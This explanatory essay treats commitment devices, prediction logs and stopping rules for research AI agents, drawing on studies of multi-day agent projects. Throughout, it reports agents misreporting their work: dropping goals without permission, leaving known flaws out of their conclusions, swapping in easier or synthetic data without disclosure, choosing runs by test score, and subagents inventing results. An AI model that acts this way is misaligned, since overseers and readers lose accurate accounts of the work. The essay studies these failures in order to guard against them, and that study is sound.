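# Commitment devices and stopping rules for AI agents that do research over many sessions

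## Research agents and commitment devices: the background

A research agent is an AI model that plans, runs and writes up research by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input. A commitment device is an arrangement that someone makes now to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Economists and philosophers developed the idea for people, who save less, eat more and give up smoking less often than they plan to. Research agents raise a related problem because, over a project of several days, an agent decides what to test, when it has enough data and which results go into the paper, often after seeing the results so far. Whether it should bind itself beforehand depends on how such projects run and why anyone makes such commitments.

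Definitions of a research agent vary. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes any system built on a large language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This excludes a chatbot that a scientist prompts step by step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that integrate the whole research cycle, from forming hypotheses to revising them after experiments. Most agents that now do machine-learning research fit King's looser category, the "agentic scientific system", which plans and runs multi-step computational work and need not interact with the physical world.

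The best recent source on how much these agents do is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without human help, 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers assign, rather than from greater ability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives average daily agent runtime as 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, which is more than one person could follow choice by choice.

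People still steer much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report under the same main title, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding months had needed at least one human intervention. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. But OpenAI measured output by length of text, and a decision to stop an experiment or drop a metric takes only one line, so agents may make more of the decisions a commitment would bind than that share suggests.

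### One project over several sessions

The harness is the program around the model. It calls the model's tools, feeds back the results, sets limits and usually writes the record of the run. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in enough detail to show how the parts fit together. The aim was to write a new version of a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, first drafted an instructions file with the model. The file contained the goals, the design decisions and a target of agreement to within 0.1% with CLASS, an established solver.

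The agent then worked on a computing cluster for a few days, writing code, running tests against CLASS, reading the output and choosing what to try next. It saved each step in Git, a system that keeps the history of a set of files. It also kept a progress file as a lab notebook, recording the current status, accuracy at various checkpoints, and which approaches had failed and why, so that later sessions would not repeat them. The solver reached sub-percent agreement with CLASS, though not in every regime. For a while the agent had tested its code at only one setting of the cosmological parameters, where many bugs could not be detected. That was a choice about how much evidence is enough, which research agents have to make all the time.

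The notebook is necessary because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. A session is one continuous stretch of work in one context. When the context fills up, the harness can apply compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so the agent can continue. OpenAI credits compaction with improving its GPT-5.2-Codex model on long tasks. Alternatively, the harness can do a reset, which clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a handoff note. Anthropic writes in an engineering post on harness design that compaction preserves continuity, while a reset gives the agent a clean slate but makes it rely entirely on the note to continue the work.

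A later session has only what an earlier one saved or summarised. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that these decisions about what to keep are irreversible, and that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Its remedy is an append-only log outside the context, from which the agent can reread earlier events. Confusingly, Anthropic calls this log the "session".

The last step of an experimental project is writing the paper. If the summary of earlier sessions keeps the best result but omits the eleven attempts before it, even an honest agent cannot report those attempts in the paper.

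### Why people bind themselves

The philosopher Jon Elster took his model case of commitment from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) lists everyday examples, many of which the economist Thomas Schelling had discussed: cutting up one's credit cards, keeping no alcohol in the house, and taking a motel room for the day to get some writing done.

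They define a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some of a person's future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". It must guard against the person's own later conduct, not against prices or other people, and it must have no strategic purpose towards others. Whether an arrangement qualifies therefore depends on the person's motive. For example, a long gym membership is a commitment device only for someone who expects to skip sessions.

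Bryan and colleagues place commitment devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. A savings account is a hard device if the saver forfeits interest after missing an instalment, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft because the only penalty for raiding it is some discomfort. The hardest devices remove an option altogether, as being tied to the mast did for Ulysses.

Why would anyone want fewer options? One answer is that preferences change over time. In the model by the economist David Laibson that Bryan and colleagues review, a person at time *t* values a course of action as

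*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …),

where *u* is the benefit or cost in each period, δ is ordinary discounting and β, a number below 1, marks down everything that is not happening now. Take β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and a chore that costs 6 on Tuesday and brings 10 on Wednesday. On Monday the chore is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, so the person plans to do it. On Tuesday it is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the person drops it. The person has learned nothing in between. Monday's self would gain from tying Tuesday's hands.

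In models of temptation, by contrast, a tempting option makes a person worse off even if they resist it, because resisting takes effort. They may therefore prefer a smaller menu even when they would have chosen well from the larger one. Finally, people bind themselves to influence or reassure others. Bryan and colleagues set this motive aside, though they do not think it unimportant. Their example is the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which commits its owner to total destruction to deter an attack.

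Commitments can also do harm, as an example from Bryan and colleagues shows. Rachel, about to go on a ten-mile training run, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Let *B* and *C* be the true benefit and cost of running, *B*₀ and *C*₀ her estimates before she sets out, and *B*₁ and *C*₁ her estimates on the road. Without the contract she would walk, because *B*₁ < *C*₁. She signs because *B*₀ > *C*₀ and she expects to change her mind during the run. The contract helps her only if the penalty is large enough to keep her running (*B*₁ + 1000 > *C*₁) and the run is worth it (*B* > *C*). If the penalty is too small, she walks and loses the money. If her first estimate was wrong, she runs when she should have stopped. Whether the contract helps therefore depends on when she has better information, and she may well know more about the cost of running once she is on the road.

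### Which of these reasons apply to an agent

A research agent usually runs on the same model from one session to the next, and nothing in it obviously corresponds to β. It may not feel temptation, but its behavior can still change with its circumstances in ways that look like temptation from outside. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it neared its context limit, and that context resets fixed this. The next model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, did not behave that way, so the resets became "dead weight". A commitment device that helps one model may therefore be useless for its successor.

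The context does change between sessions, so Rachel's case carries over with a complication. The later session has seen more results, so it may be right to abandon the plan. But it may also have lost the reasons for the plan in a compaction, in which case it knows less than the session that made the plan. Results so far are a good guide to what to try next, but they ought not to affect which metric counts as success, because an agent that picks the metric after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that favours its method.

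The need to convince others applies fully to research agents. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, though the raters agreed more on which files were released than on harder judgements such as a system's autonomy. Readers of the resulting papers often cannot tell whether a result came from a single honest test or was the best of fifty. The agent's own assurance adds little, since Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work when a human observer would call it mediocre. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for a central repository where AI-generated hypotheses are registered in advance.

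A definition of commitment devices for research agents therefore has to drop the condition that the device must have no purpose towards others. Even an agent with perfectly stable aims would have reason to bind itself, because other people have to rely on its record.

### A running example

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to test whether a new training method beats the standard one (the baseline) on a reasoning benchmark, and to write a paper. The agent has enough computing time for 40 pairs of training runs. In each pair, it trains one model with each method, using the same random seed, and records the difference in accuracy.

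In session 1 it runs ten pairs, and the new method leads by 0.9 percentage points on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the standard error of the average is 2/√10 ≈ 0.63, and the lead is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2. In session 2 the agent adds ten pairs, and the average lead is now 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.45, or 1.8 standard errors. In session 3, which starts after a compaction, the agent splits the benchmark into ten groups of tasks and finds a clear lead in geometry, and in session 4 it writes the paper.

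Session 3 is exploratory work, a search through data for hypotheses worth testing. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis with an analysis that the researcher chose before seeing the data. Science needs both, but presenting one as the other is harmful. Suppose the new method makes no difference in any of the ten groups, and each group has an independent 5% chance of showing a clear lead by luck. The probability that at least one group shows such a lead is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reporting the geometry result as though the agent had set out to test geometry hides this probability from readers and is a form of p-hacking. The agent could instead name geometry as its hypothesis and test it on the 20 pairs it has not yet run.

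Three devices would have changed the course of this project. One is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which data collection, a line of work or a whole project ends. Here the rule might be to run all 40 pairs and then stop, whatever the difference. This removes the choice after session 2, when the agent is tempted to run ten more pairs because the lead is 1.8 standard errors but would have been tempted to stop if it were 2.1.

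In a prediction log, the agent records what it expects from each experiment before the experiment runs. Before session 1, for example, it might put the chance of a lead above half a point at 70%. If the log is append-only, meaning the agent can add entries but not change old ones, then the agent in session 4 and any outside reader can check that the log contained no prediction about geometry. The log doesn't prevent the agent from doing anything, but it makes a false account of the project harder to maintain.

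Deferral passes a decision to a later session, a fresh context, another model or a person. Unlike Rachel's contract, it settles only who will decide. For example, after session 2 an agent must decide whether the method is worth 20 more pairs, and it may continue just because it has already started. It could instead give the table of results, without its own commentary, to a fresh context or a researcher to decide.

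### Stated and enforced rules

Each of these devices can be a stated rule, which is written in the agent's instructions and which the agent must apply to itself, or an enforced rule, which the harness or another party applies. Mishra-Sharma's set-up contains both. A suggested line for the instructions file is a stated rule that the agent must never save code that breaks passing tests, and the agent can edit that file. The harness can also run a loop that sends the agent back to work each time it claims to have finished, for up to 20 rounds. This limit is an enforced rule because the harness counts the rounds. The condition for leaving the loop earlier is partly enforced and partly stated. The harness waits for the word "DONE", but the agent judges whether it has met the accuracy target and may write the word.

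Another party can enforce a commitment. In Anthropic's harness for building software, one agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on what "done" meant, before the first wrote any code. The second agent then tested the result and failed it if any score fell below a threshold. In early runs, this evaluator found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work, so how firmly a rule holds depends on the judgement of the model applying it.

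Stated rules loosely resemble soft commitments, and enforced rules loosely resemble hard ones. People keep soft commitments because breaking them is uncomfortable. An agent follows a stated rule because of its training and because the rule is in its context, but compaction can remove the rule. The usual hard device for people is a fine, which has no obvious effect on an agent that owns nothing. That leaves taking the option away. In the running example, the harness could launch all 40 pairs and release no results until the last one finishes, but that would also keep the agent from noticing at the third pair that a bug has spoiled every run.

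## How research agents depart from their own plans

An agent usually writes itself a plan at the start of a long project, and often only the agent enforces it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations" to see how agents manage a project of several days. Each agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper on that question. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find their answer online, and they know the question well enough to tell whether the agent made progress.

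### Two projects of six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector for models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data, that raises an alarm when the model becomes less accurate on new data whose correct answers aren't yet known.

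For each project, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent ran in a harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of API credit for its own model calls, separate GPU credit, a virtual machine and web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any point and pass work to subagents, which are separate model instances with their own contexts. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF. The team added the sixth day after both agents had submitted drafts that their own referees rated a weak reject.

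The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including debugging rented GPUs, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 and the detector paper 1 on a six-point scale. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the results came from post hoc choices. Viet Nguyen complained that the agent behind the detector paper had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

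The team added an exploration gate because agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early. The agent could not start writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, got some basic positive results, disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after about five hours. In the detector project, the agent explored into the second day but settled on its headline finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

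The gate had two weaknesses. It delayed the writing but not the choice of method, so an agent could choose on the first day and then wait out the 48 hours. Also, the judge that could lift the gate was a subagent of the agent the gate was meant to restrain. A rule requiring the agent to run a test of a stated size on each of the three methods before choosing one would have been harder to satisfy by waiting.

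The size of the test matters because both agents gave up their best ideas after small tests. Each started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a small hand-made or synthetic dataset, and moved to a safer hypothesis when the first failed. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. Small tests often miss real effects. In the running example, suppose the new method truly leads by 0.8 points. Ten pairs of runs give a standard error of 0.63, so an agent that drops every idea without an observed lead of at least two standard errors would drop this one about 77% of the time.

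The personas agent used just over a third of its API credit and the detector agent about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. With seven hours still left, one of them announced that it had finished, although its referee had just turned the paper down once more.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the referee never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither restarted the project, although either could have given the question to a subagent whose context did not include the failed approaches, and both routinely used subagents for other jobs. The detector agent instead changed its goal and argued that the kind of detector it had failed to build could not exist. Kirgis and colleagues admit that their design may have encouraged this, because the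 agent had to deliver a paper and could not abstain.

The agents also showed instruction drift, following explicit instructions less and less as the run went on. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Both papers broke the length limits, so a conference would have rejected them unread. Each agent had one paid credit for the best AI reviewing tool available to it, but only one agent used its credit.

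### Is it the harness, the model or the question?

To check that OpenClaw was not the cause, the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This time, whenever the agent stopped early, a loop sent it back to work with a fresh review of its draft. The earlier run had underspent, but this one used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of that time went on trying out hypotheses, and the agent began to scale up a candidate solution only when most of the money had gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. The loop kept the agent working, but the setup had no mechanism to divide the budget between exploring, testing and writing. The run was somewhat better in other respects. The agent registered its hypotheses, reported a negative finding and tested its detector on a real dataset it had found, whereas Opus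 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data.

After reading the raw model calls and the code, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they define as writing a paper that tricks its reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. Seven of the collaborators they surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picked results. Instead, the agents tended to drop their more marketable claims. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. Some collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too soon is similar to reward hacking. Africa's remark about post hoc choices raises a related concern. An agent can report every number honestly and still choose its traits, measures and data in a way that no reader can take as a fair test.

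*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that its coauthors disagree about why the agents behaved as they did. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent can no longer make productive use of feedback. A commitment device that passes the question to a fresh context after a fixed number of rejections should help if the cause is lock-in, but if the agent is short of ideas, the fresh context will come up with the same ones.

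An older benchmark offers some evidence for the second view. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five published papers, removed the method from each, and asked agents to beat the baselines with a method of their own. In more than 20 runs examined on a task about teaching a model new skills without erasing old ones, all the methods followed one template under different names, even though each run started fresh. The baseline code given to the agents often suggested the idea they settled on. A restart rule would therefore probably also need to ban approaches already tried, or add some similar constraint. Most of these runs used GPT-5, which is old by now, so newer models may try a wider range of ideas.

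Two projects also provide little evidence for any conclusion. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approach to the question in mind. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They plan larger follow-ups with newer models, and Kapoor and Narayanan want to repeat the study regularly.

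### Larger samples and newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested more agents on more questions, and included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each would have to contain to succeed. Nine agents each attempted all 15. They knew the requirements in advance and had no time limit, and the harness relaunched an agent up to five times if it stopped before judging its work complete. None of the 135 submissions met all of its requirements.

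The researchers then read 64 of the runs, chosen at random. In 58 they found lenient self-verification, where the agent treats a limited check as proof that the whole task is done. In 34 they found insufficient backtracking, where the agent detects that it has missed a requirement but reports the shortfall as a limitation or settles for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21 the agent reduced the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. A run can count in more than one category.

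One example of weak backtracking comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed its target for sample efficiency and did worse on all three new materials. The agent then wrote the paper around these outcomes and checked that its records were complete. Reporting a failure openly is good practice, and a negative result can be worth a paper, but Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped pursuing an objective it had been given and had time to pursue.

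These counts pool all nine agents, so they do not show whether the newest ones keep to their plans better. The benchmark's integrity check, which covers problems such as claims of work that nobody did and numbers that contradict the logs, suggests that they may. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents failed it every time. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have graded its own work more leniently. Missing records are more relevant to commitments, and 128 of the 135 submissions lacked at least one required file or record. The required records included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, logs for each random seed and a list of what the agent had attempted. The instructions explicitly asked for these, so a written request is often not enough to get a complete plan or log.

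Giving agents more time did not obviously help. Lee and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on different papers and found that longer runs did not satisfy more of the scientists' conditions. In Garikaparthi and colleagues' runs, progress typically levelled off after about nine hours, and the best runs did not improve with another twelve hours and $10 of credit. Only 1 of their 15 main runs beat the baseline.

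*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest sample, 800 runs in which eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 tasks based on published papers from seven scientific fields. A judging agent compared each run's report with the code, data and logs behind it, looking for 45 kinds of failure. In the most common kind, which occurred in 660 runs (82.5%), the agent found a critical flaw in its own work, wrote it down and reported the conclusion unchanged. In a project on forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems, for example, the agent worked out that its baseline was broken but didn't make the one-line fix, and it opened the abstract with the resulting wrong claim.

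The exact percentage is uncertain. The judging agent agreed well with human experts overall (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Fei and colleagues place this failure in a group whose results they treat as less reliable, because those failures take judgement to spot. Even so, the pattern matches what Opus 4.8 did with its referee's reports.

Their explanation is that a self-review is only more text, written by the same model in the same run, and nothing requires the report to change as a result. They suggest that a harness could enforce the stated rule by rejecting the report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, though they did not test this. They also note that this would not help if the agent never considers a second hypothesis, because its record would contain nothing for the harness to act on.

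One reported case shows how an agent can depart from its plan without dishonesty. The agent's score was its average improvement over a reference method on six sub-problems. Five of the improvements lay between −2.38 and +0.93, but the sixth was −12.1, which pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified the sixth as the main problem and announced a focused attempt on it. When that attempt failed, the agent never returned to that sub-problem. It worked instead on one where it already beat the reference method, raising the improvement there from 0.38 to 0.79 and the average by 0.07. Halving the loss on the worst sub-problem would have raised the average by about 1.0.

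### Better than experts, given a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reached a much more favourable result. It is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it codes, so the model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight machine-learning tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the computing time counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

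Progress partly explains how this can be true of models that make such poor use of six days. In the same tests, 21% of runs with GPT-5 still improved their solution after 30 GPU hours, against 43% with the much newer Claude Fable 5.1, so the early plateau in older studies is partly due to older models. But the task is also very different. The agent doesn't choose the problem, and it gets a reliable score for each solution, usually within ten minutes. It also can't decide that it has finished, because a run continues until the computing budget or the time runs out. Jaffe and Sherburn's set-up therefore spares the agent many of the decisions that agents in the shadow evaluations got wrong, such as how much evidence is enough and when to stop.

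In a test that withheld the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score. Still, both fell by more than half, as one would expect if agents depend on a score to recognize when an idea has failed.

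The experts also kept an advantage in telling real improvements from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the result varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The experts' habit works as a small commitment because it fixes what will count as an improvement before they see one.

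Agents sometimes adopt predictions and stopping rules unprompted. In a variant of the harness, Opus 5.0 could not sit idle between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often began to write down numerical predictions for its experiments and criteria for stopping them. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance. Opus 5.0 also searched the literature more widely in this version, which may explain any gain.

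By contrast, *rTaste* (2026), from the same month, reports that agents judge their own proposals less well. Whereas *TasteVal* gives the model a problem, *rTaste* had agents propose five inexpensive experiments of their own based on a recent paper, then compared their expectations with what happened. It also cites a risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. If that is still so, people at those companies make the choices that agents in the shadow evaluations handled worst.

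### What happens to a commitment between sessions

In the cases so far, the agents departed from plans they could still consult. Over several sessions, the plan itself may also change or disappear.

The simplest reason for an agent to depart from its plan is that it has lost the relevant context. Kirgis and colleagues attribute instruction drift partly to compaction, after which the agents could no longer make good use of their early instructions. Garikaparthi and colleagues also saw summaries drop important context as runs went on. But lost context cannot be the whole explanation. Because of a bug, OpenClaw reset the agent's context 14 times in the detector project and only five times in the personas project, yet the two ended with similar failures. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent reread nearly all its instructions from a single file at every turn, and it still ran tests that were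 too small and used up its budget. Keeping a rule in context is an easy precaution, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will follow the rule.

A summary can also keep a commitment but change its meaning. Suppose that in session 1 of the running example the agent writes "run all 40 pairs, then stop, whatever the difference", and a compaction shortens this to "run up to 40 pairs". Because 40 is now only a maximum, the agent in session 3 can stop at 20 pairs if it likes the difference so far, without breaking the rule as it now stands.

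In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues audited, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and took the list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments were missing, and the agent trusted the checker in later reviews. A check on a commitment therefore has to use the original wording, because a copy may already contain the mistake.

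The opposite problem is keeping a constraint after the reason for it has gone. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) gives the clearest example. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU hours, a single agent tested roughly 100 changes to an unusual image-recognition model, one at a time. It worked first on CIFAR-10, a small set of images in ten classes, and then with a larger model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The agent found that turning off mixup, a technique that trains the model on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The best choice for two other settings also reversed. The agent had carried its old choices over without comment, and it checked them again only after a person told it to re-tune for the new scale.

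A stopping rule can also become outdated when the experiment changes. In the running example, 40 pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points give a standard error of 0.32. If the laboratory switches to a noisier benchmark with a standard deviation of 4, the same 40 pairs give a standard error of 0.63, the same as ten pairs gave on the old benchmark. An agent that still stops at 40 is following its rule, but most of the reason for choosing 40 no longer applies. Safdar and Saadeldin propose that the agent record the scale, dataset and training length for which each finding holds, and check the finding again if any of these change. The agent could record the same conditions beside each commitment.

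Their agent used a research log as its memory. Before each experiment it had to record its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the budget, and afterwards the result. When the log grew too long for the agent to use well, they had it write a digest of "empirical laws" about the model and read this alongside the full log at the start of each session. They report that the digest made later proposals more coherent, and that decisions got worse when they briefly dropped the fixed template for log entries. But a digest written to save space will tend to leave out the conditions under which a result was found, shortening "mixup hurts on CIFAR-10 with a small model" to "mixup hurts".

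The agent also departed from intentions it had only just written down. Near the end of the project, it found a modest improvement and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. In its log entries from this period, the agent repeatedly recognised that the approach was exhausted. In some, it called for a pivot to "a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation. Compaction is very unlikely to be the reason, since the intention was only one turn old.

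Yet the same agent followed other rules for weeks. It recorded its experiments in the required form, and it followed the instruction to keep a change if accuracy improved and otherwise revert it. Safdar and Saadeldin think it followed that instruction too strictly, because accepting only immediate improvements rules out any idea that lowers accuracy before raising it. Both rules applied to every experiment and called for a definite action each time, whereas the intention to pivot had no date, test or next step attached.

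Before this last phase of the project began, Safdar and Saadeldin had already required bold structural hypotheses, told the agent to assess the novelty of each proposal in its log entry, and supplied five example directions. The agent had ignored several such directions when they appeared only in its original brief, but during this phase it tried versions of all five. The new requirements still did not prevent the five narrow variations. Because this was a single run without a control and all three changes were made at once, it is unclear which of them led the agent to the new directions. Only 2 of the 18 hypotheses in that phase improved the model.

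## How an agent's choices shape the evidence it reports

Any research agent can make the post hoc choices that David Africa complained about in the personas paper. It chooses the dataset, the metric, the sample, the analysis and the runs to write up, and it writes the notes that later sessions rely on. Experiments on most of these choices suggest that an agent can bias its evidence without meaning to.

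### Datasets, metrics and samples

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports an early controlled test of these choices in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. The systems' language models may have memorized published results, so the test uses an invented task. Each item is a string of symbols, each with a shape and a colour, and a hidden rule labels the string "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

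In one study of dataset choice, each system had to pick four of 20 versions of a task, which ranged from easy to very hard and had random five-letter names. Each version had a reference score, higher for the easier ones. When The AI Scientist v2 could see these scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever the order. Neither habit requires an intent to look good, but a preference for high reference scores still means that the reported results come from an easier test than readers would assume.

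Luo and colleagues tested the choice of metric by defining two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They then corrupted some of the test labels so that one measure came out lower, which meant that a system selecting for favourable results would report only the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice followed the order in which its instructions listed the measures. When the shape-weighted measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure was lower. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, it reported neither and substituted something else, such as its training loss.

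Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse. Arbitrary choices still cause some harm, because a reader of the paper cannot tell them from motivated ones.

They also checked whether the systems used the test data during training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly could expect to score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system had used the test data, but some scores were too high for another reason. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a subset or with synthetic data of its own, and four of those five runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. According to its logs, it did so to speed up training or prototyping. Neither of the two papers mentioned the change, so readers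 could not tell that the scores came from a different test.

### Which runs to keep

Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which to develop or report. That step has access to each candidate's score on the test data. In good machine-learning practice, researchers use separate validation data to choose between methods and evaluate on the test data only once, at the end.

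Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores and had each system choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choice.

| Share of 200 trials in which the system chose | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: the best candidate on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
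| Agent Laboratory: the worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2: the best candidate on training and validation data | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: the worst | 0% | 49% |

Selecting a candidate by its test score inflates the reported result more when the test set is small. Suppose all five candidates are truly 70% accurate and their errors are independent. On 10,000 test examples, the standard error of each score is about 0.46 points, and the highest of the five scores will be about 0.5 points too high on average. On a subset of 500 examples, the standard error is about 2 points, and the highest score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Undocumented subsampling therefore makes selection by test score more harmful.

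Here the bias comes from the design of the harness. The model that writes the paper may report the winning run accurately but have no information in its context showing that the test score helped select it. Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, both from 2025 and built on models that are now old, and newer harnesses may not use test scores to select runs. But any agent that sees a test score after every run and then decides what to write up is open to the same bias.

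### Twenty analyses of an effect that isn't there

The choice of analysis allows even more freedom. Statisticians judge a single analysis by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis (usually "no effect") is true. By convention a result is significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less, so one test of a true null produces a false positive 5% of the time. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent analyses of a true null. The chance that none of them is significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is

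1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the agent reports only the significant analysis, the reader sees what appears to be a valid test with a 5% error rate, although the procedure that produced it had an error rate of 64%.

Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, because they share the same sampling error. Repeated tests as data accumulate are correlated for the same reason. For 20 two-sided tests at the 5% level with jointly normal test statistics, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64% if the tests are independent. It falls to about 42% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, to about 16% at a correlation of 0.9, and to 5% if all 20 analyses are identical. For tests of this kind, no pattern of correlation, positive or negative, can raise the chance above its value for independent tests.

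The expected number of false positives is one in all these cases. Positive dependence only clusters them, so most projects have none and a few have many. This matters for the robustness checks that agents often add to their papers. If twelve of twenty closely related analyses agree, all twelve may reflect the same chance pattern in the data.

A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of analyses. With 20 analyses, each would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which keeps the overall error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the analyses depend on one another. But the agent has to know which analyses to count. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) found in *Inference After Coding Agents* that agents do apply such corrections to their own results, but that these don't restore the intended error rate because the agent has also used the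 data to decide which analyses to count.

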